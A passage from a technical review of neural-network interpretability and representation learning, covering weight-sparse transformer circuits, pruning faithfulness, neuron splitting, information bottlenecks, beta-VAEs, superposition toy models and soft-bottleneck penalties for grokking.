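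Circuit size and loss both depend on the total number of weights, including the zeros, and on how many of them are non-zero:

| Change | Loss on Python code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer non-zero weights, same total | Higher | Smaller |
| Larger total, same number of non-zero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training data | Lower | Generally larger |

The second row matters most for the two predictions. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has more neurons and fewer connections per neuron, and it was both more capable and easier to decompose. The first row shows what a model loses when connections are removed without adding neurons.

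Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match frontier models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A similar attempt to make the dense model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect.

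### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and copies values from the tokens that match best. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the process in four steps:

1. The opening quotation mark enters the residual stream, with single and double quotes in different channels.
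2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore finds the opening quote, ignores the tokens in between, and copies the type of quote to the last token.
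4. A positive value raises the probability of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 could serve other purposes. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full training data, some had exactly the same meaning there as in the task, but others did not.

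A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model leave out the second bracket. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made the sparse model close the list with the wrong number of brackets, as predicted.

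The bracket circuit also shows that sparse weights do not remove all duplication. An attention head in the next layer performed essentially the same count again and added its result to the same channel. The researchers deleted this second copy and scaled up the first to compensate, so their final diagram is simpler than the circuit the model learned.

### Readable but unfaithful circuits

In February 2026, a researcher repeated the experiment on transformers trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, which were to match "he" or "she" to a name and to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. The circuits were readable, but there was evidence that they did not show how the models worked:

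- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The researcher changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real task.
- A circuit could lack an important step. In the full model, one attention head looked back at the name. In the pruned version, the head attended equally to every word, and it worked only because the values it copied were close to zero everywhere except at the name.
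- Nodes changed their meaning. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.
- Circuits generalised differently from the model. The researcher pruned on sentences about a man and a woman, where "refer to the first person" and "use the opposite gender from the second person" give the same answer. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of the 77 pruning runs that had reached the target loss, many gave it a probability close to 0.

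Pruning can produce such circuits because it searches for any set of nodes that gives the right answer. With thousands of nodes to choose from, it can delete some whose effects happen to cancel out. It can also benefit from the final normalisation. The pruned models had smaller activations before this step, so it amplified a weak push towards the right word into a strong one. Fixing the normalisation scale at its original value made the circuits much larger for the same loss. Doing so improved generalisation in the larger model tested but worsened it in the smaller one.

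The replication set deleted nodes to zero, whereas the original set them to their average. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, even though that would mean using around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their test is weaker than replacing each supposedly irrelevant node with values from other inputs. Their circuits did much worse on that stronger test in early experiments. Researchers who divide a network's weights into components have had a similar problem, and now delete random or adversarially chosen subsets of nodes so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination.

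The critique is about pruning, not sparse training, so sparse models could still be less entangled. But the 16-fold difference is harder to interpret if the pruning partly created the circuits. The bracket circuit has better support because it predicted the full model's mistakes on inputs not used in the pruning.

### Describing one weight at a time

Changing only one weight avoids the search over combinations. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most in a large sample of text. A language model then read the affected passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a rule for when the weight matters.

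To score a rule, they removed the weight and measured how much the loss rose. The recovery is the share of that rise eliminated by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and the inverse is the share eliminated by restoring it everywhere else. A good rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. It also applies to no more than half of the tokens, since a rule that always applied would have perfect recovery. For one weight in a model from Gao and colleagues, the rule was that the token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only at those tokens eliminated the entire rise in loss, and restoring it everywhere else eliminated none of it.

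The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights with a good rule. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
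| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

An earlier abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These figures match the results of the test on one new sample. The stricter test lowers every figure but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Changing the language model that writes the rules can shift the absolute numbers by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

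Part of the gap arises because a dense model divides its work among many more weights, so removing one often changes the loss too little to measure reliably. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models were also ahead among weights with effects of similar size, but their sample from Pythia-70M contained no weights with large effects.

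One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers. It has nine non-zero input weights, and the rules for them distinguish between numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. The neuron is therefore a union of narrower detectors, each with its own connection. Someone who looked only at its activations would call it a digit detector and miss these distinctions.

The researchers conclude that most parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, but that majority depends on counting the zeros. Even in the best model, 85 percent of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have functions that a rule about a few neighbouring tokens cannot express, such as detecting whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a successful rule is only a partial explanation, because it describes when a weight matters and not what it does.

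### Pruning a trained network

Engineers more often remove weights from a finished network to save memory or time. The network then cannot reorganise itself around the missing connections. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) found in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* that removing weights this way harms a small group of neurons most.

They identify these neurons by the shape of their output distribution. For each neuron, they collect the weighted sums that it computes over many inputs, rescale them to have mean 0 and variance 1, and compare them with a standard normal distribution. The Wasserstein distance between the two is

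W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz,

where F⁻¹(z) is the value that a share z of the neuron's outputs fall below, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the same for the normal distribution. It measures how far one would have to move the neuron's outputs, on average, to turn them into a bell curve. A typical neuron in Llama 2 7B scored 0.05, and an unusual one scored 0.52.

The researchers call neurons with high scores entangled, because they tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. They measure this tendency separately as mapping difficulty. For each pair of inputs, they divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs, after putting both on a common scale, and then average over pairs. Mapping difficulty correlates closely with the entanglement scores. A follow-up, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), found that in Llama 3.1 8B the Wasserstein distance tracks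 mapping difficulty better than simpler measures of a distribution's shape do.

This sense of "entangled" differs from the mixing of factors, and the two can disagree. In the four-ball example, with all the balls equally common, each unit of the aligned code has two equally common values, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.54. Each unit of the rotated code has three values, with the middle one twice as common as the others, which gives 0.38. The measure therefore ranks the aligned code as more entangled. This happens because sums of independent factors tend to be closer to a normal distribution than the factors themselves. Many methods for independent component analysis use non-normal outputs as a sign that they have separated the sources. A high Wasserstein distance could mean that a neuron computes something difficult, or that it detects one feature cleanly.

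The measure, Wasserstein distance, predicts which neurons are hard to prune. Sawmya and colleagues sparsified 3 percent of the neurons in every feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B using SparseGPT, an algorithm that removes weights while trying to preserve a layer's output. Sparsifying the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance did much more damage than sparsifying random neurons or those with the largest weights, means or variances. The model's performance collapsed when 95 percent or more of these neurons' weights were removed, but not when the same share was removed from random neurons. Sparing the sensitive neurons and pruning all the others more heavily did not solve the problem.

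The researchers then split the neurons by sorting each layer's inputs into 16 clusters and pruning a separate copy of the weights for each cluster, without retraining. Performance recovered much more for the high-distance neurons than for random ones, although the random neurons had less performance to recover. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, the average distance within clusters was lower than the distance before the split for 98 percent of the high-distance neurons, with a median fall of 42 percent. Mapping difficulty also fell for nearly all of them, but by a median of only 9 percent.

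Some of the fall in Wasserstein distance is expected, because dividing a distribution with several peaks often leaves simpler pieces. The 16 copies also contain more non-zero weights in total than a single pruned copy. The experiment shows that these neurons compute different things for different inputs and that one small set of weights cannot compute them all, but it does not show that the pieces correspond to separate features.

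### More neurons for the same number of weights

Some of the same researchers later split neurons without adding weights (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025, *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*). They start from an almost fully trained dense network, replace each neuron with α copies, and divide its input weights among them so that no two copies share an input. The copies also need output weights, so the researchers remove the smallest weights in the network until the number of non-zero weights returns to its original value. They then continue training and compare the result with a dense network trained for just as long.

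The main example is a logical task with 32 inputs in eight groups of four, where the right answer is "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group are on. A dense network with eight hidden neurons reached 78.7 percent accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4 percent when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7 percent when the split was random.

In theory, the random split reduces collisions, in which one neuron is connected to all the inputs of two groups and receives conflicting updates from them. If each neuron is connected to a random 1/α of the inputs and each group has k inputs, the chance that a neuron is connected to two complete groups is about α^(−2k). There are α times as many neurons, so the number of collisions falls by a factor of about α^(2k−1), which is 128 for α = 2 and k = 4.

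Random splitting can also leave a group without any neuron that receives all four of its inputs. By the same approximation, a neuron receives all four inputs of a given group with a probability of 1/16, so the chance that none of 16 neurons does is about 36 percent. This may explain why the random split did worse than the one that kept groups together.

In image classification, the gains were large for very narrow networks and almost disappeared for wider ones. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, for classifiers that receive the output of a fixed image network:

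| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.9 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.3 |

This pattern fits the idea that splitting reduces competition between features. A further test with ten neurons also fits: a random split raised accuracy by 0.8 points for 40 classes and by 5.9 points for 100. But some narrow dense networks may have trained badly. When Kong and colleagues trained the image network together with a classifier of four neurons, the dense version scored 1 percent, no better than guessing. Part of the gain from splitting at the smallest widths may therefore come from avoiding failed training.

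The evidence that splitting disentangles features is also weaker than the evidence that it raises accuracy. When classifiers received the output of a fixed image network, trying to keep related inputs together worked no better than splitting them at random. When the image network was trained too, keeping related inputs together clearly helped in one of two experiments. In that experiment, a classifier with eight neurons reached 42.3 percent accuracy, against 14.9 percent for a random split, but with 16 or more neurons the two methods were about equal. The weight vectors of different neurons became less similar, which the researchers interpret as less interference, but copies that share no inputs have a similarity of zero by construction.

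Control networks had the same number of neurons and non-zero weights, but the copies of a neuron could read overlapping inputs. They generally did worse than networks without overlap, and with large α they did worse than the dense network, so width alone does not explain the gains. But the control could also leave some of a neuron's inputs out of all its copies, so it lost information as well as allowing more collisions. Kong and colleagues have not yet tested the method on transformers. The closest evidence there is from Gao and colleagues, who found that widening a model with a fixed number of non-zero weights lowers its loss and shrinks its circuits.

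## What does a bottleneck inside the network do?

Kong and colleagues gave networks more neurons without giving them more weights. A bottleneck works in the opposite direction, because it limits how much a layer can pass on to the rest of the network. There are three common ways to build one:

- A narrow layer has fewer units than the layer before it.
- Noise blurs the activations during training, so later layers cannot rely on small differences between them. Dropout is one form of noise.
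- An information penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with how much the activations reveal about the input.

These limits have different effects. A unit that stores a real number can in principle hold any number of digits, so a narrow layer restricts the number of directions but not the amount of information. For example, the packed code c + 2s identified all four balls with one unit. Noise restricts the number of usable digits, but a network can overcome it by making its activations larger. An information penalty discourages larger activations, so the best-known methods combine noise with a penalty.

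### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. For an input X, a label Y and a code Z, the goal is to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X).

The first term is the information that the code carries about the label. The second is the information it carries about the input, and β sets the price of that information. Both are hard to compute for a neural network, so Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that ordinary training can optimise. Their encoder turns each input x into a normal distribution p(z|x), and the code z is a random draw from it. Training minimises the average over examples of

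E[−log q(y|z)] + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

- In the first term, q(y|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the right label, so this is the usual classification loss. The entropy of the labels minus the average loss is a lower bound on I(Z; Y).
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The reference r(z) is a standard normal distribution. If every input produced r(z), the code would reveal nothing about the input. The average divergence is an upper bound on I(Z; X).

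On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this method reduced a plain network's test error from 1.38 to 1.13 percent. An earlier regulariser had reached 1.17 percent, only slightly worse. The best results came when the upper bound on the information was between about 10 and 100 bits per picture. When β rose above about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the code then carried less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too few to distinguish ten digits.

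### The β-VAE

The β-VAE is a variational autoencoder (VAE) that applies the same idea without labels. Irina Higgins and others introduced it in 2017, in *Beta-VAE*, to discover factors from raw images. It maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original picture, and p(z) is the standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is the information penalty. Setting β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE, while a β-VAE usually has β above 1.

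For a unit with mean μ and noise variance σ², the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). It is zero if μ is 0 and σ² is 1 for every input, in which case the unit outputs only noise. To carry information, a unit must move its mean away from 0 for some inputs or reduce its noise, and both raise the penalty. For example, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

### A linear example

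*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) analyses a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, whose optimum has a simple formula. Suppose the data vary in two perpendicular directions, with variances of 4 and 1, and the decoder assumes a fixed noise variance v = 0.5 in its output. The reconstruction term is then minus the squared error divided by 2v, plus a constant. Multiplying the penalty by β has the same effect on the optimum as replacing v with βv.

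The optimum depends on how each direction's variance λ compares with βv:

- If λ is greater than βv, the code carries ½ ln(λ/βv) nats about that direction, and the squared error along it is βv.
- If λ is βv or less, the code ignores that direction and the decoder always outputs the average. The squared error is then λ.

| β | βv | Nats for variance 4 | Nats for variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
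| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Raising β from 1 to 4 removes the weaker direction completely and leaves the stronger one with a third of its information.

Lucas and colleagues prove that when the variances differ, each active unit at the optimum encodes exactly one principal component, which here is one of the two directions. If both variances were 4, the objective would have the same value for every rotation of the code, so it would not determine the axes.

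The principal components may not be the true factors. Suppose colour c and size s are independent, each with variance 1, and that the total amount of red in a picture rises with both. Let the data be √2(c + s) in one direction and (c − s)/√2 in the other. The variances are again 4 and 1, but the units now encode c + s and c − s, as in the rotated code. With β = 4, only c + s remains. The penalty favours the directions in which the data vary most. These directions match the independent factors only if the factors have perpendicular effects of different sizes.

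A tight bottleneck favours whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, even for images, which are not linear. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, gave a model the true factors of the dSprites pictures, added learned noise to each factor, and let the total information rise from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model used only the horizontal and vertical position, since an error of a few pixels in position ruins the reconstruction. Size followed at about 6 nats, then shape and rotation. Because the model received the factors already separated, the experiment shows which ones are worth encoding first but does not show that a model would discover them. A tight bottleneck would also discard shape in favour of position, which is a risk for anyone who cares about shape.

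### Why units often line up with factors

β-VAEs often give factors their own units, even though the standard normal distribution favours no particular axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, attribute this to the encoder's noise, which is independent across units. Designers probably chose independent noise because it makes the calculations easier.

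In the earlier example, colour changes the output by 2 and size changes it by 1 in a perpendicular direction. If the colour and size units have noise variances a and b, the noise adds 4a + b to the squared error. For precise units, the penalty depends on the noise mainly through −ln a − ln b, so a fixed penalty roughly fixes the product ab. If ab = 0.01, the best choice is a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, which adds 0.4 to the error. In the rotated code, both units affect the output equally, and the noise adds 2.5a + 2.5b. The best choice is then a = b = 0.1, which adds 0.5.

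The aligned code does better because it can be precise about colour, where errors matter more, and less precise about size.

With more units, the loss depends on the product of the sizes of their effects, and this product is smallest when the effects are perpendicular. Rolínek and colleagues extend this to nonlinear decoders by considering small changes around each data point. They assume that each unit is either precise or pure noise, a pattern that appeared early in training in all their experiments.

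They also tested the explanation by allowing the noise to be correlated across units, which makes all rotations equivalent again. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score, a variant of MIG, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. Independent noise therefore seems to cause most of the alignment, although the 0.33 average is still low and individual runs varied widely around it. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the mechanism finds the factors only in data where their effects have the right geometry.

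### Penalties on total correlation

Perpendicular effects do not make units independent. Rolínek and colleagues note that this is why later methods, such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a term that promotes independence. The term penalises the total correlation,

TC(z) = KL(p(z) ‖ p(z₁) × … × p(z_d)),

which compares the joint distribution of the units with the one they would have if they were independent.

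The β-VAE's penalty already contains the total correlation. Averaged over the data, the penalty equals

I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(p(zᵢ) ‖ N(0, 1)),

where N(0, 1) is the standard normal distribution. Raising β increases the weight of all three terms, so it discourages dependence and information together. An extra weight on TC(z) alone discourages dependence without directly discouraging information, which lets the code keep more detail.

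When the factors are correlated, the extra term can favour the rotated code, like other preferences for independence. For two normally distributed units with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). If colour and size have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the total correlation is 0.51 nats for the aligned code and zero for the rotated one.

### Too much pressure, or too little

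Researchers say that a unit has collapsed when its distribution is nearly the same for every input, so that it carries almost no information. Lucas and colleagues trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 units on MNIST and varied the decoder's noise variance, which has much the same effect as varying β. They counted a unit as collapsed if its penalty was below 0.01 nats for at least 99 percent of inputs:

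| Noise variance | Collapsed units | Total penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 | 27% | 125 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 369 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 696 |

On celebrity photographs, the share of collapsed units was 81, 3, 33 and 0 percent for the same four variances, so it did not fall steadily.

Collapse can simply mean that a layer has more units than it needs. When Lucas and colleagues let training adjust the noise variance, 48 percent of the units had collapsed on MNIST and 55 percent on the photographs in the models with the best average fit. Collapse can also be a sign that training failed. On MNIST, models that started with a variance of 10 ended with 74 percent of their units collapsed and a worse fit than those that started at 1, even though their final variances were similar.

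Many researchers blame the information penalty for collapse, so they start training with a low weight on it. Lucas and colleagues found that the units typically collapsed again once the weight returned to normal. They prove that, in the linear case, the penalty adds no local optima to those that already exist when maximising the probability of the data directly. Units collapse in that case because the noise variance is fixed too high, so the model does better by treating real variation as noise.

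Too little pressure causes a different problem. Burgess and colleagues trained VAEs on pictures of a single blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1, the model spread these two factors over four units, and small changes in a unit sometimes made the blob jump or appear twice. With β = 150, it used two units, and the blob moved smoothly. The β = 1 code resembles a fractured representation because it handles position differently in different regions. This suggests that a bottleneck can remove such duplication from a code, but the example is very simple and does not show what happened to the computation inside the encoder.

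High values of β usually make reconstructions blurry. To avoid this, Burgess and colleagues replaced the penalty with γ|KL − C|, where C is a target for the information and γ is a large weight. They raise C gradually during training, so the model can learn the most useful factors first and add detail later. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* calls this method AnnealedVAE.

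### From less information to invariance and independence

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, offer a more general argument for bottlenecks. They define a nuisance n as anything that affects the input x but is independent of the label y. For a code z, the argument runs as follows:

1. Everything the code reveals about the label and the nuisance comes from the input, so I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n).
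2. The label and the nuisance are independent, so I(z; y, n) ≥ I(z; y) + I(z; n).
3. If the code keeps everything the input reveals about the label, then I(z; y) = I(x; y).
4. Therefore I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

For example, if each picture clearly shows one of ten equally common digits, I(x; y) is 3.3 bits. A code that meets the condition in step 3 and carries 5 bits about the picture can carry at most 1.7 bits about any nuisance. If it carries only 3.3 bits about the picture, it can carry no information about any nuisance.

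To test this, Achille and Soatto covered parts of MNIST digits with ten small squares in random places. As they reduced the information in the network's weights, the code's estimated information about the squares fell, while its information about the digit stayed constant.

This is a good argument for invariance but not for disentanglement, because the ideal code discards nuisances instead of giving them separate units. It also does not favour any particular axes, because, as Achille and Soatto point out, any reversible recoding of z has the same information and invariance.

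Their argument for independence is based on the weights, which they multiply by random noise during training. This limits how much information the weights can hold about the training data. For a single linear layer with roughly normal outputs, they prove that more noise lowers I(z; x) + TC(z). The proof limits only the sum, so TC(z) could still rise if I(z; x) fell by more. Their bound for several layers covers only I(z; x). They also define "disentangled" as having independent units, and the rotated code can meet that definition.

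The theory has clearer support as an account of overfitting. Achille and Soatto trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. When the penalty on information in the weights was low, the networks memorised the labels. At a penalty close to the one the theory predicts, they abruptly became unable to do so. With the real labels, a wide range of penalties allowed a network to learn the task without much memorisation.

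### Is compression necessary for generalisation?

Achille and Soatto also argue that ordinary gradient descent limits the information in the weights without an explicit penalty. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made a related claim about activations in 2017. They measured I(h; x) and I(h; y) for the hidden layers h of a small network during training and reported two phases. Both quantities rose in the first phase. In the second, the information about the input fell, which they interpreted as the network discarding irrelevant details and therefore generalising.

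In the master's thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry*, Cheong (2025) recounts the main objections. In 2019, Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that the second phase depended largely on the activation function and the method of measurement. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network used tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and they estimated information by sorting these outputs into 30 bins. As training moves the inputs to tanh further from zero, most outputs move into the top or bottom bin. The estimated information then falls even if the exact outputs still identify every input to the network.

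If the input is continuous and the network adds no noise, I(h; x) is infinite for almost every network, so it cannot fall during training. The apparent loss of information may have come from activations for the same class moving closer together.

Cheong therefore used two measures that avoid the problem. One compares the spread within classes to the distance between them. The other measures only the information that the remaining layers could extract. In experiments with two networks on two datasets, deeper layers were more compressed, but there was no separate compression phase. Compression correlated with generalisation in only one of the four network-dataset combinations. Cheong concludes that compression is not necessary for generalisation.

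Four combinations are not many, but together with the earlier objections they make it hard to defend the claim that compression is the general reason why networks generalise. An imposed bottleneck can still be useful. Alemi and colleagues added noise, which made the information in their code finite, and the penalty reduced the test error. The evidence therefore favours treating compression as one possible regulariser.

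### Five features in two dimensions

A narrow layer can also increase entanglement, as Elhage and colleagues showed with their toy model of superposition. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter code and then rebuilds it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The loss is the squared error for each feature, weighted by its importance. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

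Suppose there are five features but h has only two dimensions. If the features are always present, the model stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. The linear VAE similarly drops the weakest directions. If the features are equally important and each is present only 5 percent of the time, the model stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

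Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is present, with value 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative values. A negative bias b can remove the two values of 0.31, and longer directions can offset its effect on the correct readout. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the output is exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. These settings underestimate features with lower values, so the trained model has a bias closer to zero.

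Errors are larger when features occur together. If the first and third features are both present with value 1, the same setting outputs 0 for both of them and 0.45 for the second feature, which is absent. When each feature is present 5 percent of the time, only about a tenth of the inputs with any features have more than one, so the model gains more from storing all five than it loses from these errors. When features are present more often, the errors become too common for storing all five to be worthwhile.

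The model needs the ReLU at its output to remove the interference. Elhage and colleagues explain that without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile. The model is then linear and learns the principal components, no matter how sparse the features are.

In this model, h has no privileged basis, so the directions need not line up with units. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with ten features, five hidden neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer. Its neurons tended to represent one feature each when the features were dense, and more neurons became polysemantic as the features became sparser.

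### When narrowing separates features and when it mixes them

Narrowing a layer can help separate features that are usually present, vary independently and have perpendicular effects of different sizes. Something else, such as the independent noise in a VAE, must still determine the axes, and the layer may lose the weakest features. If the features are sparse and the next layer is nonlinear, narrowing tends to pack them into overlapping directions instead.

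Correlated features can merge even without superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model on six features in three pairs, where the members of a pair were always present or absent together. When the features were very sparse, the model stored all six as a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became less sparse, each pair gradually collapsed into a single direction for the sum of its two features, and the model could no longer tell the two apart.

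Limiting information does not necessarily have the same effect as limiting width. A feature that is present 5 percent of the time and otherwise absent has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, so five independent features contain only 1.4 bits. The features overlap in the toy model because the model has too few dimensions, not because they contain too much information. A wide layer with an information penalty could in principle give each feature its own unit. The toy model had no such penalty, so its results do not show whether training would find that solution.

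## Can a second network push a layer towards simpler representations?

A narrow layer sends everything through a few units, including details that the task needs. A soft bottleneck keeps the layer at full width and adds a second network, usually an autoencoder with a narrow middle, that is trained to reconstruct the layer's activations. The reconstruction error is added to the main network's loss as a penalty, so training favours activations that follow a simple pattern. The main network can still pass on something more complicated if the task needs it, but the penalty is higher. The second network is not used after training.

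Training a transformer together with SAEs works on the same principle, but SAEs limit how many entries are active at once, while a soft bottleneck limits how many numbers can describe the layer in total.

### Why not just narrow the layer?

Bhalodia, Elhabian and colleagues (2019), in *CoopSubNet*, attached an autoencoder to one layer of an image network. If f is the layer's activations and f̂ the reconstruction, the loss is

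L_task + α‖f − f̂‖²/‖f‖².

As with the co-trained SAEs, dividing by the size of f prevents the main network from lowering the penalty just by shrinking its activations. For the first 5 percent of training, the main network learns alone, so that its activations are worth reconstructing when the penalty begins.

One experiment compared the second-network method with a real bottleneck of the same width, training on 600 MNIST digits. A network with neither reached 93.2 percent accuracy.

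| Width of the bottleneck | Soft bottleneck | Narrow layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 9.8 |
| 16 | 95.1 | 93.1 |

The narrow networks with one or four units did no better than guessing. Four units can represent at least some of the differences between digits, so these networks probably failed to train.

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*. A bottleneck also filters the gradients that travel back through it. If it replaces the activations of two units with their average, for example, a gradient that would raise one and lower the other by the same amount cancels out before reaching the earlier layers. Early in training the bottleneck's weights are still close to random, so it may block directions that the task needs. A penalty leaves the task's gradient intact and only adds its own.

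### Small datasets and adversarial attacks

The soft bottleneck helped most when data were scarce. Bhalodia and colleagues raised accuracy from 90.2 to 93.7 percent with 300 training digits, but only from 99.3 to 99.4 percent with all 60,000. On a set of 240 photographs of faces, the error in locating points such as the corners of the eyes fell from 6.86 to 3.03 with the soft bottleneck and to 5.89 with a narrow layer. The photographs show only 24 people, and the researchers split the photographs at random, so the same faces probably appeared in training and testing, and the result may not carry over to new faces.

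Sanyal and colleagues used a linear second network, a matrix of limited rank that has to map the activations to themselves. A separate term keeps the activations from shrinking. They tested the method on adversarial examples but included none in training. For ResNet-50, a deep image network, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures stayed at 95.4 percent. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, accuracy rose from 7.8 to 77.0 percent.

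That figure overstates the network's robustness. The attack used the network's own gradients, but accuracy was only 28.0 percent on pictures altered to fool an ordinary network. An attack designed for a particular network should do more damage than a borrowed one, so the penalty probably made the gradients less useful to the attacker without making the network as robust as it appeared. The smaller ResNet-18 does not show this pattern. Its accuracy rose from 4.4 to 17.9 percent under the direct attack and was 31.5 percent under the borrowed one. Some of the gain in robustness therefore seems real, but it is much smaller than the main result suggests.

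The activations became simpler. The researchers took a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty, compressed its last hidden layer to five numbers, and trained a new classifier on them. The classifier reached 72 percent accuracy on a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, compared with 48 percent for a network trained without the penalty.

### Fewer dimensions and earlier generalisation

Later work uses grokking as its test. A network groks when it fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Researchers usually study this with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. There are few possible problems, so a researcher can train on some and test on all the others.

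Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, does without a second network and penalises the surplus dimensions directly. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the variances of a layer's activations along its principal components, and let d* be the target number of dimensions. The penalty is

Σ_{j>d*} μ_j.

If the variances are 4, 1 and 0.5 and the target is one dimension, the penalty is 1.5. This equals the error of the best linear autoencoder with d* code units, so the method amounts to a soft bottleneck whose second network is always optimal. The penalty starts after 1,000 or more training steps and grows gradually.

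The table gives the average number of steps, in thousands, before the network generalised. The third task is to work out the combined effect of two reorderings of five objects.

| Task | Fully connected network | With penalty | Transformer | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 362 | 6.9 | 66 | 33 |
| Division modulo 97 | 331 | 8.4 | 89 | 49 |
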